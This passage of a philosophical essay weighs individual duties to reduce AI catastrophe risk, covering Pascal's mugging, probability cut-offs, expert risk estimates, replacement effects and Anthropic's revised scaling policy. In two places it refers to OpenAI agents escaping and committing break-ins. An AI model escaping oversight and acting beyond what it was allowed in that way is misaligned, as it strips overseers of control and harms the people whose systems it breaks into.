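Cappelen and colleagues consider several replies. An optimist denies that a safety failure is certain. Her reply requires safety to improve faster than the danger grows, because making failures rarer only postpones the next one until AI is more powerful. They doubt that safety can improve that fast, since it depends on fallible people and equipment, and the last steps towards perfection are the hardest, whereas doing damage takes no precision. They argue that if people use AI to improve safety, the same abilities could cause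 harm, and sooner or later the danger will outpace safety for a while.

Others reject the second premise and propose measures to limit the damage when AI fails, as a safety net does when a climber falls. Still others say we should look beyond the first failure, because a severe failure might teach us more than a mild one, or the benefits of AI might outweigh the harm. Cappelen and colleagues think the same obstacles create serious problems for all these replies.

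The third premise seems more vulnerable than they allow. Chalk is dangerous because the climber can't get far without it. But if companies will build much more powerful systems whether or not anyone makes them safe, withholding safety research won't stop AI from becoming more powerful. In that case, if the research would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 20 per cent to 10, withholding it in the hope of an early, milder failure would leave the chance twice as high as it would have been with the research.

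An early failure also helps only if it stops the climb or makes people more careful. It might, but people can apparently take warning from something far short of 10,000 deaths. The escape of OpenAI's agents killed nobody, and it came to light a week before the "Pacing the Frontier" letter.

The argument counts most strongly against work that persuades a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back, and not at all against campaigning to persuade the company to hold back.

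### Evidence that would narrow the estimates

Some of this uncertainty can be studied. Fellowships that train safety researchers turn away nearly everyone who applies, often for reasons close to chance. Comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed would show how much a fellowship changes what people do next. Funders could also compare projects just above and just below their cut-off. If the projects they funded in 2026, with three times as much money as in 2025, turn out much weaker than the 2025 projects, the returns to extra funding are falling steeply.

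To find out whether safety work speeds up AI, researchers could trace which safety methods companies later used to make products more capable, and ask engineers how long it would have taken to find a substitute. It is easier to test whether safety work creates false confidence. An experimenter could show officials or managers the same description of an AI system, add a reassuring safety report for a random half of them, and see whether that half ask for fewer precautions. If a weak report reassures them as much as a strong one, the engineer has reason to worry about producing weak ones.

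The last link is from better methods to a lower probability of catastrophe, and it can't be checked against an observed outcome. Forecasters can still estimate the probability of a catastrophe if the field stays the same size and if it doubles. The difference between these estimates is the most important number in the table. It would be more credible if it came from people who have good records on shorter-term questions, such as whether a new safety method will prevent a known kind of failure, and who have no careers in AI safety to defend.

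## Should a very small chance of preventing a catastrophe count?

If an engineer's career lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by 7 in a million, it saves 59,000 lives in expectation. The chance that it makes no difference to whether a catastrophe happens is still more than 99.999 per cent. Defenders of expected value think the stakes are high enough to outweigh the low probability of making a difference, but some philosophers object that anyone who reasons this way would give up almost anything for a far-fetched promise.

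### Pascal's mugging

In a 2009 example by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal is almost certain that the stranger is lying. But if he gives the promise even a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, paying gives him a million happy days in expectation, which is surely worth ten livres.

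*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) explains why Pascal should not give the stranger's claim zero chance of being true. On the standard account of learning from evidence, someone who gives a claim zero chance can never come to believe it, yet Pascal should take the claim more seriously if the stranger actually showed him the Seventh Dimension. Once Pascal gives the claim some chance, the stranger can offset his doubts by promising more. This works only if Pascal's doubts grow more slowly than the promises, but he would be lucky if they always grew fast enough to protect him.

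Infinite rewards make the problem worse. Barrett argues in *In Defence of Moderation* that if tiny chances count in full, we should spend our lives on whichever acts are even slightly more likely to produce infinite value. We could avoid this conclusion if the chances always cancelled out exactly, but he thinks that would be "suspiciously convenient".

Kosonen repeats Balfour's version of Pascal's mugging, which involves no magic. A man in a pub tells Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable. He says that the brewery that makes his favourite ale is also developing a vaccine and needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so Pascal can save humanity by buying him a pint. His request is uncomfortably similar to an appeal for money to prevent an AI catastrophe.

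### Ignoring small chances

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century that we treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicholas Smith (2014) and Bradley Monton (2019) defended versions of this rule. According to Kosonen, Monton thinks we ought to ignore such chances, while Smith thinks only that we may. Anyone who follows the rule needs a cut-off below which they treat a probability as zero.

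| Who proposed it | Ignore chances below | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man ignores this chance of dying today |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | Nobody loses sleep over the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying today |
| Monton | about 1 in 2 quadrillion | He treats 50 tails in a row as impossible |

The engineer's chance of 7 in a million is below Buffon's cut-off, almost exactly at Condorcet's and about 14 billion times Monton's. Monton says the choice of cut-off is subjective within reason, so two people who ignore chances below a cut-off could give her opposite advice.

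Small chances can also add up. Someone who ignores a daily 1 in 10,000 chance of death ignores a 3.6 per cent chance over a year. Monton and Smith therefore say that a person should consider similar choices together, and Pruss (2022) suggests applying a related rule to whole policies rather than single decisions.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that someone who ignores a possibility because it is unlikely stops caring how unlikely it is. A factory owner who ignores any chance below 1 in 100,000 would not pay a penny to reduce the chance of an explosion from 9 in a million to 1 in a billion. What gets ignored also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. A 10 per cent risk of catastrophe over a century, spread evenly, is less than 3 in a million per day, so someone who applied the same cut-off to each day separately would ignore the whole risk.

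### Ten thousand people who do nothing

Suppose that people ignore chances below 1 in 100,000. Ten thousand of them could each lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by 1 in a million, at some sacrifice to themselves, and their efforts would add up. Each considers three possibilities: a catastrophe happens whatever she does, her work prevents one, or none happens whatever she does. She ignores the second because its chance is only 1 in a million, and in the other two her sacrifice would achieve nothing. Everyone therefore does nothing, and the probability of catastrophe is one percentage point higher than it need be. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, that adds 82 million expected deaths.

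This happens only if the discounter applies the cut-off to her chance of making the difference. If she applied it to the probability of the catastrophe itself, a 10 per cent risk would be well above the cut-off, and she would prefer a risk of 9.9999 per cent.

Kosonen's own example is an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless it is stopped. Each of many defence systems has a tiny chance of stopping it, but if enough of them fire, one will probably succeed. Discounters ignore the tiny chance and don't fire, because firing has a small downside, and the asteroid hits. Parfit calls this kind of case an each-we dilemma, in which each person does better by a theory's standards but all together do worse. He argues that ordinary morality also leads to such dilemmas, since it tells parents to favour their own children. But those parents have different aims, whereas everyone at the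 defence systems wants to stop the asteroid.

Kosonen uses the example to defend longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in our most important decisions. She estimates that a $10,000 donation to AI safety lowers the probability of an AI-driven catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion. If donors can ignore a chance that small, they should give to a malaria charity instead. Otherwise, AI safety does more good even if humanity never settles space, as long as it can expect to last at least 265 years.

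She argues that discounters can avoid the dilemma by considering the chance that everyone's efforts together will succeed, which she puts at no less than 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion of donations. If they refuse, she argues, their rule leads to disaster. She concludes in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023) that discounting does not undermine longtermism either way. This is persuasive against a very low cut-off, but a discounter who uses Buffon's would ignore even $1 billion of donations unless their chance of success was at least ten times her cautious estimate.

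### Replies open to discounters

A discounter could lower the cut-off until such failures hardly matter. If all 8.2 billion people ignored a chance just below Monton's cut-off, they would give up a combined chance of only about 4 in a million. But the lower the cut-off, the harder it is to be sure that the stranger's promise falls below it, because few people can tell whether they think something has one chance in a trillion or one in a quintillion.

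On Smith's view, a discounter could also say that each of the 10,000 may ignore her chance but doesn't have to. The discounter then isn't telling anyone to do nothing. But if all 10,000 do nothing, none of them has acted irrationally, and the extra percentage point of risk remains.

The most promising reply is to consider everyone's chances together, as Monton and Smith already do for one person's choices over time. The 10,000 people then have a combined 1 in 100 chance, and none of them is permitted to ignore it.

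On this reply, what a person should do depends on other people in a strange way. If the other 9,999 took up different careers and the remaining researcher's chance was still 1 in a million, the rule would imply that she should stop, although her work would do as much good as before. It is also unclear whose efforts to include. Kosonen imagines many planets, each with its own asteroid and one unreliable defence system. If the people on each planet consider only their own chance, nobody fires and all the planets are lost. But it is hard to see why people on Earth should need to know what is happening on distant planets before deciding whether to fire.

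### Shared risks and far-fetched hypotheses

A person's chance of preventing a catastrophe can be small because she is one of many people reducing a substantial risk, or because the whole hypothesis is far-fetched. Suppose the mugger's promise has a 1 in a million chance of being true. If 10,000 people pay him, the chance that any of them benefits is still 1 in a million, because they all depend on his having magical powers. In contrast, the chances of the 10,000 people who could work against an AI catastrophe add up to 1 in 100. Kosonen notes that a discounter who considers everyone's chances together can therefore ignore the mugger and still tell the 10,000 to act.

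The difference also matters to people who reject cut-offs. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that if we think of each choice as part of a longer series, all but the most risk-averse of us would want to maximise expected value every time. This is plausible when the series contains many separate chances and at least some are likely to succeed. It doesn't help Pascal in a dialogue by Kosonen, where Satan offers to flip a biased coin every fifty years. Heads would bring bliss to an unimaginable number of planets, and tails would bring everyone on Earth fifty years of agony. Each flip has a positive expected value, but the chance of even one head in all 20 million flips is one in a googolplex, so people who always accept will almost certainly suffer for a billion years.

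To see where AI catastrophe belongs, we can split one person's chance into three parts:

chance that she prevents it = chance of a catastrophe without this kind of work × chance that such work could prevent it × chance that her contribution makes the difference

If these are 10 per cent, 10 per cent and 1 in 10,000, her chance is 1 in a million, and 10,000 people like her could together have a 1 in 100 chance. A proposed remedy may be far-fetched even if the danger is real. Suppose a bizarre method has a 1 in 100,000 chance of working and needs only one person to try it. Her chance is again 1 in a million, but other people would not raise it by joining her.

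### What experts think the chance is

AI Impacts, a research group, has been asking AI researchers about this since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the group's latest survey, which collected answers in December 2024 and was published in September 2026. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the view of Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites two older sets of forecasts, and Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) reports forecasts made by AI systems.

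| Who | What they were estimating | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction within ten years | more than 10% |
| Nine expert forecasters, 2023 | Death of most of humanity by 2200 | 30.5% |
| 89 superforecasters and other experts | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI forecasters, 2026 | About a billion deaths by 2050 | less than 5% |

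The questions differ, so the figures don't measure the same disagreement. The figures also depend on who is asked. Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and its sample probably contains too few people from the leading companies. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that people attending a Harvard event on the subject gave an average estimate of 50.5 per cent beforehand.

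The philosopher Carissa Véliz says in The Irish Times that predictions about AI are "all over the place because we are clueless". *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such estimates do not come from a validated method. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that nobody can test the claim that AI will kill everyone.

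These are good reasons not to trust any one figure, but they don't show that the true probability is tiny. We could ignore AI catastrophe as we ignore the mugger only if we were confident that its probability was below the cut-off, and we can't be confident of that if we are clueless about the probability. Even 0.38 per cent is 380 times a cut-off of 1 in 100,000. There is also some relevant evidence, such as the break-ins by OpenAI's escaped agents. Harford suggests that we can learn something about larger losses from smaller ones of this kind.

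The spread in risk estimates still matters for individuals. Suppose, as before, that the field has 2,000 people and logarithmic returns, and also that doubling it removes a tenth of the risk. The next person then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 22 in a million if the risk is 30.5 per cent, and by 0.3 in a million if it is 0.38 per cent. A cut-off of 1 in 100,000 would exclude only the smaller of these chances, and Monton's far lower cut-off would exclude neither. Such surveys also don't show whether a particular method could prevent the catastrophe, so a researcher can't use them to show that her own approach isn't far-fetched.

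### The group's chance or one's own

On the expected-value view, a person's reason to join a campaign depends on how much her joining improves its chance of success, not on how large that chance is overall. Participation accounts come closer to letting her count the group's chance as her own. On Wieland's version, her reason to join gets stronger as the group becomes more likely to succeed.

These views can imply opposite choices. Suppose an engineer can spend her evenings either campaigning for a treaty or helping a small team study how to verify compliance with one. If either effort succeeded, it would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

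| | Chance of success with her | Increase because of her | Expected lives she saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 50% | 1 in a million | 8 |
| Small team | 2% | 1 in 100 | 82,000 |

If she chooses by the group's chance of success, she will join the campaign, where she is hardly needed. If she chooses by expected value, she will join the team, which is surely better. But by the same rule she should also give her evenings to a stranger who promises to save a large enough number of people by magic.

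She could avoid both mistakes by using the group's chance to decide whether a possibility is too far-fetched to consider, and her own effect to choose the best of the remaining options. With a cut-off of 1 in 100,000, she would choose the team over the campaign, and either over a stranger whose promise is less likely than that.

A commenter on *summary tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, an online summary of Kosonen's paper, objects that a utilitarian has no reason to care about the group's chance, because she can choose only her own act and cannot make 9,999 other people act. Kosonen suggests that evidential decision theory might help. This theory evaluates an act by the results one should expect on learning that one has done it. If the engineer's decision is good evidence that thousands of similar people will decide the same way, she can count much of what they would achieve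 as a reason to act. Causal decision theory counts only what her own act would bring about, so their decisions give her no additional reason.

Some of these disagreements are about facts, so evidence could change our estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, whether a method could prevent it, how many people are working on it and whether their chances of success are independent. But no forecast could settle whether a rational person may ignore a known chance of 1 in a million, or whether she should care what the other 9,999 could achieve. If someone tells the engineer that her chance is too small to matter, she can ask whether he would say the same if it were known to be 1 in a million. They disagree about AI if he says that figure is far too high, and about rational choice if he accepts it and still tells her to ignore it.

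## Refraining from harm and contributing to prevention

The Sunday driver adds a little greenhouse gas to the air, whereas an engineer who ignores an appeal to work on AI safety does not make AI more dangerous. Most people think that duties not to harm are stricter than duties to help, so that it is worse to push a stranger into a river than to fail to pull him out. If they are right, inefficacy may excuse someone who declines to prevent a catastrophe more readily than someone who contributes to one.

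A consequentialist who compares only results gives no weight to the distinction between refraining from harm and contributing to prevention, so Kagan's argument applies to prevention unchanged. The helping view does too, since pouring a pint into the cart already contributes to relief. For everyone else, the distinction could matter a good deal.

### Harming and failing to help

Cullity asks why, if people should pay $550 to offset their own 25 tonnes of emissions, they shouldn't pay again to offset somebody else's. He suggests that the case for paying again is weaker because reasons to prevent harm are arguably weaker than reasons not to cause it, paying twice costs more, and a person is less closely connected to the harm that other people's emissions do. But he doesn't know how to weigh these factors, so he can't say that the first payment is required and the second is not.

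Someone who wants to prevent deaths can also choose which cause to fund. On Bressler's hotter path, offsets at this price cost about $98,000 per death prevented, assuming they work. A malaria charity that saves a life for $5,000 would save nearly twenty people with the same money. Giving to the charity is therefore the better way to fulfil a general duty to prevent harm, which isn't tied to one problem, but a duty not to harm people with one's own exhaust is hard to discharge by saving different people from malaria.

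If Sinnott-Armstrong's argument that a person may drive because the exhaust changes nothing is sound, it also excuses people who decline to help, such as someone who keeps $20 that would change nothing for a campaign. Yet he thinks that individuals must press their governments to act, even though they need not give up the drive. He thus treats a duty to contribute to prevention as stricter than the duty to refrain from harm, which reverses the usual order. To defend this, he would presumably have to compare expected effects.

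Someone who condemns a drive for fun need not condemn refusing to help. If the drive takes 17 minutes from other people's lives in expectation, an hour's fun may not justify it, but that does not mean we must give up an hour whenever doing so would give strangers another 17 minutes of life.

For AI, the stakes may matter more than the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it. If failing to prevent a death is only a hundredth as bad as causing one, turning down a safety career that would save 59,000 expected lives is still as serious as causing 590 expected deaths. The estimate of 59,000 could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, so the facts are a bigger source of doubt than the moral distinction. A better excuse for turning down the career may be that changing careers demands far more of a person than skipping a drive.

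### The lifeboat and the lookout

Cullity also considers duties that do not depend on what one person's act achieves. Eight people on a beach see someone drowning and could save him by rowing out in a lifeboat. If seven get in and the eighth stays on the beach, they will still save the man but have to row a little harder. Cullity thinks the eighth acts wrongly, because he is either callous towards the drowning man or unfair to the rowers. But if nobody else gets in, the eighth has no duty to sit in the boat alone and row in a circle. He should see whether he can gather a crew.

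This makes it hard to condemn driving, because there is no effective worldwide effort for the driver to join, only smaller ones. Cullity doesn't discuss AI, but his example of a rowing crew seems to fit AI safety better, since people are already working together on it. He adds that a larger crew does not reduce what each member can be asked to do. If twenty swimmers could rescue someone by swimming in relays, each should be willing to swim as far as a lone rescuer should.

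But the eighth man had nothing better to do. An engineer who supports a malaria charity is already contributing to another collective effort, and it would be harsh to call her callous or unfair for not joining work on AI safety. The duty to join also depends on how much good the group can expect to do, which is far less certain for AI safety than for a lifeboat crew.

Suppose a gang asks a man to guard the door during an assault. The police never come, so he never has to shout a warning, and someone else would have stood there if he had refused. Cullity thinks the man still does wrong, because he has directed his conduct towards the gang's purpose. "Someone else would have done it" is a poor excuse for the lookout, but a good one for a ninth person on the beach when the boat has eight oars and eight rowers.

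### Doing enough

Nobody can have a duty to contribute at every opportunity. Similarly, Nefsky proposes an imperfect obligation for climate change, which lets Ms. Green drive to the woods now and then. Nefsky says her discussion also applies to activism.

Nefsky's proposal seems to fit prevention better than harm. A campaigner can reasonably take an evening off because she has done enough this month, but a gang's lookout can't excuse himself by saying that he guards the door only occasionally. The proposal is plausible for car trips only because each trip is so unlikely to hurt anyone.

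It is also easier to refrain from several harms at once than to contribute to several causes. In one day, a person can avoid driving, eating chicken and buying dresses made by slaves, and avoiding one makes it no harder to avoid the others. But she can't spend the same evening campaigning for AI regulation, famine relief and prison reform. If she had a separate duty to do enough about each cause, she would soon run out of time. An imperfect duty to contribute must therefore let her choose which causes to support, when, and how much to do, so it does not require her to do anything about AI in particular.

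This freedom has limits. On one version of an imperfect duty, each person must do a fair share of what everyone together ought to do. Noggle, whom Nefsky discusses, objects that this would let someone who had done her share walk past a person drowning in a pond. Nefsky answers that the objection has less force if the view covers only contributions that are very unlikely to make a difference on their own. So an engineer who discovers a dangerous flaw in a system her company is about to release can't justify keeping quiet by saying she has already done her share this year.

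Nefsky also points out that a fair-share view can require people to vote in every election unless they have a strong reason not to, because each person has only one chance to vote in each. Some chances to prevent an AI catastrophe may also come only once. Ms. Lavish can at least partly make up for this year's flights by staying at home next year, but someone who puts off working on AI safety may find that the outcome is already settled.

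### When someone else would do it

Refraining often fails to prevent harm because someone else does the act instead. Venkatesh allows that expected value may deal with acts whose effects are tiny, but argues that it cannot deal with pre-empted acts. If another chemist is certain to do equivalent weapons research, George's acceptance does not make the research any more likely.

One person's emissions can also pre-empt another's. If people will eventually burn all the fossil fuel in the ground, a driver who saves a gallon leaves it for somebody else. Under a cap on emissions, her restraint may only free a permit for someone else to use. Venkatesh mentions that some environmentalists buy permits and retire them, which leaves fewer for everyone else. Contributing to prevention can therefore work even when refraining doesn't.

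He is right about a replacement who is certain to come and equally harmful. Real cases are less tidy, and a simple formula covers them:

harm prevented by refusing = harm of taking the job × (1 − chance of a replacement × replacement's relative harm)

Suppose an engineer's work on more powerful AI systems would raise the probability of catastrophe by 1 in a million, causing 8,200 expected deaths. Relative harm is the harm a replacement would do if she refused the work, divided by the harm she would have done.

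| Who takes the job if she refuses | Expected deaths her refusal prevents |
|---|---|
| Certainly someone who does equal harm | 0 |
| 90% chance of someone who does equal harm | 820 |
| Certainly someone less able, who does 80% as much harm | 1,640 |
| 90% chance of someone who does 80% as much harm | about 2,300 |
| 90% chance of someone who does 120% as much harm | about −660 |

Venkatesh suggests in a footnote that, when replacement is uncertain, George's need for the salary and the chance of a more dangerous rival taking the job might cancel out the chance of the post staying empty. They might, but an exact balance would be a coincidence. Expected value can therefore guide people whom others may replace, though taking the job sometimes has the higher expected value.

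George's case still differs in an important way from that of the butcher's customer, whose smaller chance of triggering an order is offset by a larger crate. If the chance that a post stays empty falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the job does not become more harmful to make up for it, so the value of refusing falls by nine tenths. Judged by expected results, each engineer could then be right to take the job, even though it would be far better if they all refused.

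There can also be a threshold when others are available to replace those who refuse. Suppose 100 equally able engineers could fill ten posts. The first 90 refusals change nothing, and each one after that leaves a post empty. If an engineer thought every number of refusals among the other 99 equally likely, hers would have a 1 in 10 chance of leaving a post empty. This equals the average effect of a refusal, since 100 refusals would empty ten posts. So expected value can show that some pre-empted acts matter, as it does for chicken purchases. But if an engineer knows that only a handful of the hundred have scruples, she knows that refusals will fall far short of the threshold.

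Restraint sometimes prevents harm only if nearly everyone cooperates. In an example from Kahn, twenty people release one chemical into a lake, thirty release a second and forty release a third. If any amounts of the three mix, they produce a gas that kills six people. On a principle she takes from Parfit, only the twenty have to stop, because they are the smallest group that could prevent the deaths. But if one of them continues, the six still die. Under Kahn's own rule, all ninety have to stop. But if one person in each group continued, the other 87 would have stopped without preventing any deaths, whereas one person might save all six by warning them to stay away.

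### Jobs, boycotts and donations

The effect of an engineer refusing a job making AI more powerful depends partly on where her replacement comes from. If he leaves a rival company, that company has a vacancy to fill. When able engineers are scarce, each company may fill its vacancy by hiring from another, leaving the industry short of an engineer. Her refusal can therefore slow the industry even if the job she refused is filled within a week. If her replacement would otherwise have worked on safety, her refusal also leaves the safety field with one fewer researcher.

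A customer who cancels her subscription to a chatbot is more like someone who gives up chicken. The company loses her money, but if it has more would-be users than its computers can serve, somebody else will use the capacity she frees. If she switches to an equally careless rival, she mostly just changes which company gets paid. Switching to a more careful company could do some good even if the industry doesn't shrink.

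The formula also works for joining a safety team, with benefit in place of harm. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the team would otherwise have hired someone 80 per cent as good, the new recruit adds only 28 per cent of what she does there. However, the applicant she displaced may do useful safety work on another team, which would make up for some of this reduction. That won't happen if safety posts are scarce and he leaves the field.

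A contribution adds nothing to a project that others will fully support anyway. Suppose a charity needs $1 million, and a large foundation will supply whatever other donors don't. A $10,000 gift then saves the foundation $10,000, and the gift's effect is whatever the foundation does with that money. If the foundation spends it on a project that is 60 per cent as good, the gift does 60 per cent as much good as it would if the charity depended on it. This is a serious possibility in AI safety, where one funder expects to supply more than half of the money in 2026.

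### A company's version of the argument

In September 2023, the AI company Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its systems reached the next level of capability. A revised policy took effect on February 24, 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund write that the company has dropped the pause commitment and will adopt some stronger safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

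Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the main reason for the change. The overall risk depends on several developers, and if one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic argues that stopping alone could therefore make the world less safe, as in George's dilemma with a zealous rival. Its announcement of the change (2026) adds that tests often could not establish whether a system had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a system had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a costly pause.

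Anthropic has kept its existing safeguards and promises regular reports on the risks of its systems. It also commits to following its recommendations for the whole industry when it can be confident that competitors are doing the same. Johnson's herder could similarly offer to limit her grazing when she can be confident that her neighbours are limiting theirs.

Critics doubt that Anthropic could set aside its old promise so easily. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Williams and Freund confirm that the policy had an escape clause, though the original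 clause covered only an "extreme emergency" and Anthropic broadened it in the second version.

Williams and Freund also worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release systems with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own promises. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning and might have prompted the collective action that Anthropic says is missing. They think Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should push harder for regulation. On balance, though, they prefer Anthropic's honesty about its constraints to a promise it would not keep.

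Anthropic's argument depends on what share of its work rivals would take over if it paused, and how many times as dangerous their work would be. By the formula for George, a pause makes things worse only if the product of these figures exceeds 1. If rivals took over 90 per cent of the work, theirs would have to be at least 11 per cent more dangerous. Anthropic wrote in February that this situation had not yet arisen, and repeated it in version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on July 8. Every company can believe that its rivals are more careless, and each benefits from believing it. A leading developer's contribution is also not negligible, since a pause could influence regulators and rivals in ways the formula leaves out.

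The distinction between harming and failing to help also counts against the company. Cullity observes that the complaint against racists in a racist society is that they mistreat people, not that they leave the burden of behaving decently to others. Likewise, a company that exposes everyone to an unacceptable risk is not merely failing to contribute to safety. Anthropic can reply that, unlike the lookout, it is trying to protect the potential victims. Whether this is a good reply depends on whether a pause would leave them in greater danger.

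### Measuring substitution

AI companies have much of the relevant evidence on hiring. When an engineer turns down an offer, the company knows how long the post stays empty, where the eventual recruit comes from and how managers later rate the recruit's work. Work visa lotteries would allow a cleaner test, because chance decides which teams lose a recruit. If teams that lost one had achieved as much a year later as teams that didn't, engineers would be highly replaceable, at least when teams lose them one at a time.

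Researchers could study competition by looking at what happens when a company delays a system or withdraws it from a country. If its customers move to less careful rivals and those rivals speed up their releases, Anthropic's fear is well founded. If the rivals use the delay for more testing, a unilateral pause is worth more than Anthropic supposes. A delay of a few weeks would be weaker evidence about a year-long pause, since rivals need time to hire staff and build data centres.

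To estimate how much a donation displaces other funding, researchers could compare safety organisations that received a large unexpected gift with similar ones that didn't. If other donors then gave the first group 80 cents less for every dollar of the gift, most of it would in effect have gone to whatever those donors supported instead. Without waiting for such a study, a donor can ask a charity's largest funder how much it would give if she gave nothing.
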